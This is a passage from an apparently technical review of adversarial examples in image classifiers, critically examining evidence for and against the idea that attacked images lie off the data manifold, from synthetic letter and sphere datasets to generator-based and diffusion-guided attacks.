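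Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, with exceptions. One network kept 43% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 although its classes had participation ratios (a measure of dimension) between 1,397 and 3,016. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the ratios for deer, dog and horse were 80, 133 and 140, and samples from those three manifolds looked like the animals, while samples from high-dimensional manifolds looked like noise.

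Salvatore and colleagues conclude that excess dimension causes fragility, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. They support this with a toy calculation that models the perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid in 3,072-dimensional space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The calculation supports the direction of the effect, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the L2 length of a full 8/255 attack.

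If a network's confidence varies continuously, every image it classifies with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small region of images that also exceed 90%. The perceptual manifold therefore has the full dimension of pixel space in the strict sense, while the participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread across directions.

The sampling method may itself produce part of the correlation. Sampling starts from uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, and their participation ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the perceptual manifold. Consistent with this, the squared distance from the starting noise to the final sample falls towards zero for the networks with the highest ratios. If so, the participation ratio and the fragility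 partly measure the same property, and their correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. A better test would be to train a network specifically to have smaller perceptual manifolds, since none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

### Fragility without a manifold

Some theorems prove that adversarial examples exist without assuming anything about where the data lie. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks with random, untrained weights. They prove that, for a fixed input $x$ whose values are mostly not close to zero, a single gradient step with length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is the root-mean-square pixel value, typically around 0.5, though the theorem multiplies it by an unspecified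 constant.

The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The output at $x$ is at most some constant $a$ in size. The gradient there has norm at least $C$. And within a distance of $2a/C$ the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its norm stays above $2C/3$. Following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3},$$

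which is more than enough to cross zero. The theorem needs a fixed number of layers, limits on their widths and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU itself but allows smooth versions of it.

Melamed and colleagues object that earlier theorems of this kind cover untrained networks, which nobody deploys. Their own result shows that when the data fill only a subspace, training leaves the component of the weights perpendicular to that subspace random, so the trained network remains fragile in those directions, as a random network is. They also describe a result for trained networks that doesn't require the data to lie in a subspace. In 2022, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that if the training points are nearly at right angles to one another, training a two-layer ReLU network for long enough produces one that small perturbations can fool at every training point. The theorem holds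 only for a strictly limited number of training points.

These rival explanations are hard to tell apart. The gradient of a random network points in no special direction, so, like any random perturbation, it lies almost wholly in the normal directions by chance. Finding that adversarial perturbations are almost entirely normal would therefore also fit an explanation that does not involve the manifold. Interventions distinguish the explanations better. For example, Melamed and colleagues flattened the network only in the normal directions and attacked it again, which was possible because they knew exactly which subspace their data occupied.

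## Do ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold?

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of real photographs lies, so nobody can directly measure how far an adversarial example is from it. Experimenters instead use one of three methods. They can generate synthetic images from a formula, so that the manifold is known, but the results may not hold for photographs. They can train a generative model on real images and treat its outputs as the manifold, but any fault in the model distorts the result. Or they can measure a quantity that should change when an image leaves the manifold, such as the probability a model assigns to the image.

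Even a random perturbation is almost entirely perpendicular to a manifold with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Testing whether an attack confined to the manifold still fools the classifier is therefore more informative than measuring how far an ordinary attack moves off it.

### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset called FONTS for this purpose in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, drawn at 28 × 28 pixels and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers describe the transformation, so the manifold for a given letter and typeface has six dimensions, and a program can compute any point on it.

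They trained small convolutional networks on these letters and attacked them with projected gradient descent, using an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and stopping as soon as the label changed. For each adversarial example $\tilde x$ they then searched for the closest image on the manifold,

$$\pi(\tilde x)=\mathrm{dec}(\tilde z),\qquad \tilde z=\arg\min_z\|\mathrm{dec}(z)-\tilde x\|_2,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the program that turns the six numbers $z$ into an image. The search almost always led back to the original image, so the distance to the manifold was essentially the length of the perturbation. The attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

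They repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST for which no such program exists. They approximated the manifold with the flat subspace through the original image spanned by 50 nearest neighbours. The distance to this subspace again roughly equalled the length of the perturbation. Some background pixels also have the same value in every EMNIST image, so an attack that changes them produces an image that cannot occur in the data, whatever its distance from the subspace.

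These distances don't show that adversarial perturbations lie closer to the normal directions than random noise does. A random perturbation of a FONTS letter has on average 6/784 of its squared length in the tangent directions, so its distance from a locally flat manifold is about 99.6% of its length. For the 50-neighbour subspace, the figure is about 97%. The measurements do rule out a large tangent component, since a perturbation with half its squared length in tangent directions would have a distance of only 71% of its length.

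Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a right angle. Suppose the expected loss $g$ is constant on the manifold near $x$, as it roughly is when a network classifies all the neighbouring images correctly and confidently. Then $g$ does not change along any tangent direction $v$, so

$$\nabla g(x)\cdot v=0,$$

and an attack that follows the gradient must leave the manifold. The argument fixes the direction of the gradient but not its size. The premise must also fail near some images, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too.

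### Searching only along the manifold

To find them, they perturbed the numbers that generate an image instead of its pixels. The attack looks for a small change $\zeta$ to the code $z$ that raises the loss of the classifier $f$ on the resulting image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big),\qquad \eta=0.3.$$

For FONTS, the decoder was the exact program. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity portraits), they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so that changing the code would not turn, say, a 5 into a real 6. A VAE-GAN is an autoencoder with an additional network that penalises rebuilt images for looking artificial.

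On-manifold adversarial examples existed in every dataset but were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Ordinary perturbations resembled noise, while the on-manifold attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, the generator was poor and many of the images were unrealistic, so those results provide little evidence about the true manifold.

Stutz and colleagues claim that these on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new data. They trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. As the test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, though the relationship was looser on Fashion-MNIST than on FONTS and EMNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly depended on the test error, except in adversarially trained networks. This suggests that ordinary attacks exploit different mistakes from on-manifold ones,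 since more data should otherwise have made both attacks less successful.

A valid on-manifold adversarial example is by definition an image that the data could contain, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error. However, a classifier with low test error could still be vulnerable everywhere if its rare errors were spread out so that one lay near every image. The correlation across training-set sizes is evidence that this did not happen in these datasets, but it could still happen in others.

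They also tested a practical consequence of the claim. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on clean FONTS images, especially when training images were scarce. The benefit shrank on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GAN matched the data less well. Replacing the VAE-GAN with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations restored the gain. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images on FONTS to reach the same clean accuracy.

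### Curves whose labels can be recomputed

Stutz and colleagues fixed the class of each decoder, which keeps the attack away from places where one class turns into another. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this restriction with synthetic datasets called Squiggles. Each 60 × 60 image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, 1,200 numbers determine a sum of sine waves, which gives 100 points on the curve, and these points determine the image. Each point has two coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600.

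A program can recompute the true label of any image on the manifold after an attack by joining the 100 points and checking whether the curve crosses itself. If the attack has made the curve cross itself, a changed prediction does not count as an error.

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer convolutional network, on 66 million images without repeating any. A pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. They then attacked the 1,200 numbers used to generate each image, trying nine budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most damaging budget, 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8%.

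The two budgets are in different units, but the on-manifold attack does not seem to have been too small. Larger steps were less effective because they often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. A better search might still find more on-manifold errors, since a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

The known labels also made it possible to measure each image's difficulty by the smallest step in the generating numbers found to change its true label, with a smaller step meaning a harder image. About 6% of ordinary images were within 0.01875 of such a change, compared with 53% of the images the network misclassified without any attack. Images misclassified after a pixel attack were no harder than ordinary images, so the attack caused errors on images with obvious labels. Images misclassified after the on-manifold attack were on average closer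 to a change of label, and many of the curves look ambiguous to a person.

In a further experiment, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the training images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They describe this as inflating the manifold until it contains the attacked images.

That description is a little misleading. Noise of this size in 3,600 pixels almost always has a length close to 4.8, so hardly any noisy training image lay within 0.15 of its clean original. The noise therefore can't have put training examples around the attacked points. It more likely made the network flatter around the manifold, mostly in normal directions because there are so many more of them than tangent directions. The intervention supports the off-manifold explanation, although the noise also affected the tangent directions. Even in the noise-trained network,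 the off-manifold part of the perturbation accounted for most of its effect.

Kindermans and Staats are cautious about whether their results apply to photographs. Their training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet and had no ambiguous labels, and they note that noise training has worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate against an attack of the same strength per pixel, slightly worse than at the lower resolution.

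### The probability of an attacked photograph

For photographs, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used probability as a stand-in for distance. They trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10. This network predicts each pixel value from the values before it, reading the image row by row, and multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

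To decide whether a new image is unusual, they counted how many of the $N$ training images had a probability no higher than its own. If the count is $T$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if the images come from the same distribution as the training images. Song and colleagues then attacked a network with 92% accuracy, allowing changes of up to 8/255. They used a one-step gradient attack, an iterated version of it, and two methods (DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner) that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 15%. The PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probabilities to images from all four attacks, although it was trained without using the classifier or the attacks. The two gradient attacks, whose perturbations were larger, were the easiest to detect.

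Random noise of the same maximum size also made the images improbable, yet the classifier still labelled 87% of them correctly. Low probability is therefore not enough to cause an error. Song and colleagues suggest that networks share a bias that happens to make them generalise well to noisy images, but that does not extend to adversarial directions.

Probability is also a sensitive measure in high dimensions. If a perturbation raises a CIFAR-10 image's negative log-likelihood by 0.1 bits per value, the probability of the whole image falls by a factor of about $10^{92}$. A large drop in probability can thus correspond to a tiny distance, and it gives no information about direction. The PixelCNN also detected changes that lowered the probability better than changes that raised it, and an attacker who takes the model into account may be able to avoid changes that lower it. Song and colleagues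 also used the PixelCNN to clean images before classification, but an attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) cut the accuracy of that defence from a claimed 46% to 9%.

### Passing images through a diffusion model

A later test replaced the PixelCNN with a diffusion model. In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) ran the model backwards to turn each image gradually into noise, then forwards to turn the noise back into an image. They did this to both clean and attacked images, then trained a second network to tell the two sets of results apart.

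On CIFAR-10 the detector was right for 97.4% of images when the attack was AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, and for 95.4% when it was projected gradient descent. The ImageNet results, on a balanced set of clean and attacked images, varied with the attack:

| Attack on ImageNet | Budget | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 1/255 | 93.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 8/255 | 99.8% |
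| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 96.3% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 98.7% |
| DeepFool | smallest found | 93.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | smallest found | 88.9% |

Lorenz and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that adversarial examples do not belong to the manifold the diffusion model has learned. The results show that the attacks leave recognisable traces, but they are doubtful evidence that the attacked images lie off the manifold. The detector was trained on labelled examples of attacked images, so it could use any regular trace of an attack, whether or not the image lay on the manifold. It did badly on kinds of attack missing from its training data, which would be odd if it had learned to recognise distance from the manifold in general. In their comparison on ImageNet, a detector based on Fourier coefficients, which uses no diffusion model, did slightly better against AutoAttack at 4/255 (97.1%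 versus 95.8%).

Another problem is that the transformation would return the input unchanged, perturbation included, if a computer solved it exactly, because the backward and forward runs follow the same deterministic equation in opposite directions. Using more steps makes the solution more exact, and the detector's accuracy on the weakest gradient attack rose from 53% with 250 steps to 93% with 1,000 and 96% with 2,000. This increase would be expected if the detector were mostly detecting the original perturbation. Training the same detector on untransformed images would show how much the diffusion model contributes.

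### Networks that learn from the perturbations

The best-known challenge to the off-manifold account is the relabelling experiment, which trains a new network only on perturbed images with wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports two versions. The attack pushed each image towards either a random class or a class determined by the image's original class, and this target class became the new label. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean images.

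| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.) The last row is the harder test. There, every dog might be labeled a cat and every cat a deer, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn to label clean images wrongly. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network must therefore have learned something about clean images from the perturbations, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to non-robust features.

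The simplest off-manifold account cannot explain this result. Suppose two classes lie in a flat subspace, and the attack moves each image along a normal direction $u$, by $+c$ if the new label is +1 and by $-c$ if it is −1. With random new labels, a linear classifier that starts from zero learns a weight along $u$ and almost nothing else. Clean images have no component along $u$, so the classifier performs at chance on them. If every label is reversed instead, the classifier also learns to associate each class's visible content with the opposite label, and it performs below chance.

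Real data are not perfectly flat, though, and a direction in which they vary little can still carry information about the label. Suppose one visible coordinate has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with standard deviation 0.3. A hundred faint coordinates each have means of +0.01 and −0.01, with standard deviation 0.01. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives about 11 for the visible coordinate and 100 for each faint one. A typical image of the first class scores $11+100\times100\times0.01=111$. Shifting every faint coordinate by −0.02, a perturbation of length only 0.2, changes the score to $11-100=-89$ and flips the predicted label.

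The shifted values are ordinary for the other class, so a new network trained on such images with random target labels would learn a pattern that works on clean data. But the attacked image as a whole is nothing like a natural one. Measured in standard deviations, its faint coordinates have moved by

$$\sqrt{100\times(0.02/0.01)^2}=20.$$

It has left the region where the data lie, even though the perturbation is made of a pattern found in the data.

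Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this example, with two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They measure a step $v$ by its Mahalanobis length $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, which is its size in standard deviations, and show that vulnerability arises from the mismatch between this length and Euclidean length. Mahalanobis length comes from a Riemannian metric whose matrix, $G=\Sigma^{-1}$, is the same at every point.

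The relabelling experiment is compatible with the claim that adversarial examples lie away from natural images, but it is evidence against the idea that the classifier's behaviour there is arbitrary because training never constrained it. At least some of the steepness comes from patterns the network learned because they helped it classify clean images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

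Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without using such features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call examples of this kind *adversarial bugs* and measure how common they are.

They attacked one ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and ran the resulting images through four more networks that differed only in their random initialization. The score compares the change in the four networks' averaged output with the change between two clean images of the two classes. It is about 1 when the changes are equally large and close to 0 when the averaged output hardly changed, which means the perturbation exploited something peculiar to the attacked network. The table shows how many successful attacks scored below 0.1.

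| Attack budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the weakest attack's successes were bugs, but almost none were at the usual budget of 8/255. In an adversarially trained network, far fewer attacks succeeded at 8/255, but 36.6% of those that did still scored below 0.1.

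Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment. New networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy on clean images when the target classes were random and 33.4% when they were fixed. With perturbations designed not to affect the other four networks, the figures were 11.3% and 7.8%. These are close to what the flat-subspace argument predicts for purely normal perturbations, which is chance accuracy for random targets and slightly less for fixed ones. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of bugs to their original label, while 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one.

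Bugs therefore behave as expected if they come from leftover random weights, while the other adversarial examples behave more as if they come from a boundary tilted along thin but informative directions. This evidence is indirect, because the score measures agreement between networks, not distance from the manifold. Five networks of the same design might also share a weakness unrelated to the data. The proportions come from one older architecture on small images, and the tests with known manifolds are older still, so the proportions may differ in large current classifiers.

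### Interference between features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. On natural images only a few features are active at once, so they interfere little with each other.

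An attacker can make the interference from many features add up. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising one of those features by 0.71 changes the target by 0.071. Raising all 50 by 0.1 is a perturbation of the same length, $0.1\times\sqrt{50}\approx0.71$, but it changes the target by $50\times0.1\times0.1=0.5$, about seven times as much.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time. When features were rarer, the network used more superposition, and attacks of a fixed relative size generally damaged its output more. Adversarial training reduced both the damage and the superposition.

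But changing how often features appear also changes the shape of the data. If each feature is present 10% of the time, a typical input has about ten nonzero features and lies on one of many ten-dimensional flat pieces. If every feature is always present, the inputs fill all 100 dimensions. An explanation based on normal directions would therefore predict the same trend. In the toy network, clean inputs activated few features, while attacked inputs activated many interfering ones at once, a combination that is rare in sparse data. Superposition may thus complement the off-manifold account by explaining why a network is steep away from the data. It may also explain why the new network in the relabelling experiment learns from the perturbations, since they are made of pieces of useful features.

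There is less evidence from real networks. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks of varying robustness, all trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations from a small number of features at a time, which should be harder when there is more superposition. The activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. This measures superposition only indirectly. A causal test would require directly changing the superposition in a real classifier, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

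## Can an image that stays on the manifold still be adversarial?

Stutz and colleagues found that attacks confined to the data manifold sometimes succeed, so the lack of training constraints off the manifold cannot be the only reason networks are fragile. They explained the resulting mistakes as ordinary generalisation errors. An accurate classifier makes few such errors, but for some high-dimensional data, geometry explains why one still lies close to most images.

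### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a problem whose data manifold is known exactly. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on, so the point's distance from the centre determines its true label.

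They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. Next they ran projected gradient descent, but after each step they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre:

$$\max_{\hat x}L(\theta,\hat x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat x\|_2=\|x\|_2.$$

The moved point therefore stays on its sphere and keeps its true label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. These errors are on-manifold adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the manifold is known exactly and the labels are certain.

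### Why a rare error is close to almost every point

On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squared coordinates of a point add up to 1, so each squared coordinate averages $1/n$ and a single coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. In 500 dimensions, a typical point is therefore only about 0.045 above or below the equator, whichever axis is chosen as north, and nearly all of the sphere's surface lies within a few degrees of the equator.

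Suppose that a classifier's errors form a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. On an ordinary globe, this cap reaches down to a latitude of about 78 degrees, and the straight-line distance from its edge to the equator is 1.27. In 500 dimensions, the cap has to reach down to about 6 degrees to cover 1% of the surface, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it.

A cap is also the best arrangement of errors for the defender. Gilmer and colleagues use a theorem from geometry, an isoperimetric inequality, according to which no other set of the same size is further from a random point on average. This gives an upper limit on the average distance $d$ to the nearest error for any classifier with error rate $\mu$, whatever its architecture. The limit is approximately

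$$d\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. It is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 5.20 for one error in ten million.

| Dimensions | Limit on distance, 1 error in 100 | Limit on distance, 1 error in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
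| 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Two random points on such a sphere are about 1.41 apart, so all these distances are short. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the spheres and found that the average distance to the nearest error was always close to the limit. So on this dataset, a defender can push errors much further away only by greatly reducing the error rate.

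Errors are not inevitable, however. One of the three designs squares the outputs of its hidden layer, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. With unlimited training data it reached a perfect solution. With a million training points it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were outside the range.

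A network can be so accurate with the wrong coefficients because, for a typical point, those that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. If half of the coefficients are 1.1 and the other half are 0.5, the sum for a random point on the inner sphere is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and would have to deviate by almost nine standard deviations to reach 1. But the network misclassifies any point with more than five sixths of its squared length in the coordinates with coefficient 1.1, because the sum is then above 1. An attacker can reach such a point from a typical one by moving only about 0.36.

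### Do photographs behave like the spheres?

Unlike a sphere, photographs vary more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST to check whether this matters. They drew a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, with 1% of the digits beyond it. The average L2 distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. So the error rate alone doesn't explain why errors are so close on MNIST. An adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, but its nearest errors were an estimated 5.0 away.

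They also tried a boundary across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. Only 0.01% of digits lay beyond it, but the average distance from a digit to the boundary was only 0.084. This is the tilted-boundary effect that Tanay and Griffin described.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites two proofs about other kinds of data. One shows that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data are spread out enough, for example uniformly over a hypercube. The other shows that they are avoidable if each class is sufficiently localised. It is still unknown which of these conditions natural images satisfy.

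Intrinsic dimension matters too. The attack of Gilmer and colleagues found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and many estimates of the intrinsic dimension of photographs are below 100. But that attack may have missed some errors. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) instead used an evolutionary search, which tries many variations of an input and concentrates on the most damaging ones, without using gradients. On simple artificial data with 20 dimensions, it found errors near almost every correctly classified point until the training set reached a critical size. That size grew almost a hundredfold when the dimension rose from 20 to 100. In 500 dimensions, even ten million training points were not enough.

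Madan and colleagues then applied the search to realistic images. They rendered about half a million pictures of three-dimensional objects, with camera and lighting settings drawn from fixed ranges, and searched for small changes to those settings that made a network fail. The renderer defines the manifold exactly, and the choice of object fixes the true label. Changes to the camera caused an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% in camera position. Changes to the lighting caused an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%.

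This is strong evidence that on-manifold errors exist in image data, but weaker evidence about accurate classifiers. The networks were only 58% to 82% accurate before any attack, so it is not surprising that a wrongly classified view was often close to a correctly classified one. The rendered images also give little direct support to the theory that most data points lie close to a true boundary between classes, because moving a camera never turns one object into another. Madan and colleagues nevertheless take the results as support for that theory.

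### Attacks inside a generator's range

For photographs, experimenters need a substitute for the manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried two in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. One was the set of all images a generative model can produce. Like Stutz and colleagues, they attacked the classifier by changing the code from which the model generates an image, rather than changing the pixels directly. They used generators that also take the class as an input, to preserve the true label. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack.

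| Dataset | Standard network, pixel attack | Standard network, code attack | Adversarially trained, pixel attack | Adversarially trained, code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones. For standard networks, their figures support this only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is just two percentage points. For adversarially trained networks, the difference is large on every dataset, but the attacks' budgets are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, while the on-manifold attack could move by up to 0.1 in the generator's code space, which may change the pixels far more. Adversarial training prepares a network only for changes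 within the pixel budget, so it is not surprising that these networks fail against larger ones.

The ImageNet row also needs caution because its figures are identical to those Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) reported in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* for a dataset they call On-Manifold ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues say they adopted the same settings. To build that dataset, Lin and colleagues trained an image generator called StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, then replaced each photograph with the most similar image the generator could produce. Every image in the dataset therefore lies exactly in the generator's range, but the results describe generated images, not photographs. The small budget is the only part of the attack's formula that helps prevent the new code from producing an image of another class.

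### Attacks along the directions of greatest variance

Xiao and colleagues also tried a flat subspace as a substitute for the manifold. They computed the principal directions of each class, ordered by how much the images vary along them, and let the attacker move only along some of them. On CIFAR-10, an attack along the 500 directions of greatest variance cut a standard network's accuracy to 12%, and an attack along the 500 directions of least variance cut it to 22%. Both attacks had the same L2 budget, which makes this comparison fairer. An unrestricted attack cut accuracy to about 5%.

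The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the tilted-boundary explanation, in which a network should be most fragile along the directions of least variance. It also disagrees with Xiao and colleagues' theory, which models each class as a Gaussian and uses the negative log-likelihood as the loss. A step of length $v$ from the mean along a direction of variance $\lambda$ then raises the loss by $v^2/2\lambda$. With $v=0.1$, the increase is 0.005 for a variance of 1 and 0.5 for a variance of 0.01, so an attacker limited to a fixed step length should prefer the directions of least variance. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial training neglects on-manifold examples, but their experiment on the standard network shows the opposite preference.

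However, the result doesn't show that the successful attacks stayed on the manifold. Estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension are far below 500, so the attacker had many ways to move off a curved manifold. For example, a double exposure of two cat photographs differs from either one mostly along the principal directions of the cat class, but it is not a natural photograph of a cat.

### Following a curved manifold in pixel space

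Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, approximated a curved manifold without a generative network. They used rendered pictures of seven types of vehicle, seen from every compass direction and from 45 angles above the horizontal. Two angles therefore describe each view of a vehicle. A technique called diffusion maps links each picture to its near neighbours and derives smooth coordinates from the resulting network of links. The attack then repeats four steps:

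1. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss.
2. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along two estimated tangent directions.
3. It moves the picture along that part.
4. It projects the result back onto the estimated manifold.

Mahler and colleagues fitted each manifold to pictures of a single vehicle type, so the true label should not change. The method also recovers the two angles, so a person can check the result against renderings. In one example, the attack started from a pickup truck seen from 30 degrees above and found an error at about 39 degrees. The training pictures covered only 10 to 30 degrees, so this error was outside the training distribution. In a second example, the manifold covered only angles used in training. The attack made the network mistake a luxury SUV for a box truck, apparently because of a reflection on the SUV's side that was rare in the training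 data. Mahler and colleagues present these as worked examples and give no success rate.

They also report that the tangent part of the gradient was several orders of magnitude smaller than the full gradient. Much of this difference is due to the number of dimensions. A colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, so projecting a random vector onto two directions would shrink it by a factor of about 160.

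### Guiding a diffusion model towards a wrong label

Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, used a diffusion model that takes the class as an input. Their method, ScoreAG, starts from noise and removes it gradually, but adds two terms to the score at each stage:

$$s(x_t)+s_y\,\nabla_{x_t}\log P\big(f(\hat x_0)=\tilde y\big)-\frac{s_x}{2}\,\nabla_{x_t}\|\hat x_0-x^*\|_2^2.$$

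Here $x_t$ is the current noisy image and $\hat x_0$ is the model's estimate of the final image. The second term pushes the estimate towards the wrong label $\tilde y$, and the third keeps it close to the original image $x^*$. Without the third term, the method creates an adversarial image from scratch.

ScoreAG reduced the accuracy of standard classifiers to 0% on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 68% accuracy under a strong pixel attack at 8/255, but only 48% under ScoreAG. ScoreAG has no fixed budget, though, and Kollovieh and colleagues increase $s_y$ when an attack fails.

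The study also had 60 people label 200 CIFAR-10-sized images to test whether the modified photographs kept their true labels. The average L2 distance between the modified photographs and the originals was 0.68, above the usual limit of 0.5.

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the human majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Modified photographs | 2% | 94% |
| Synthetic images, no attack | 94% | 94% |
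| Synthetic adversarial images | 0% | 70% |

The attack on existing photographs almost always preserved the label. For synthetic images, people disagreed with the intended label in 30% of cases, so counting every changed prediction as a success would considerably overstate the attack's strength. The selection procedure probably contributes to this disagreement, because the study included only synthetic adversarial images that the classifier labelled differently from the intended label. This favours images in which the generator failed to draw the intended class properly.

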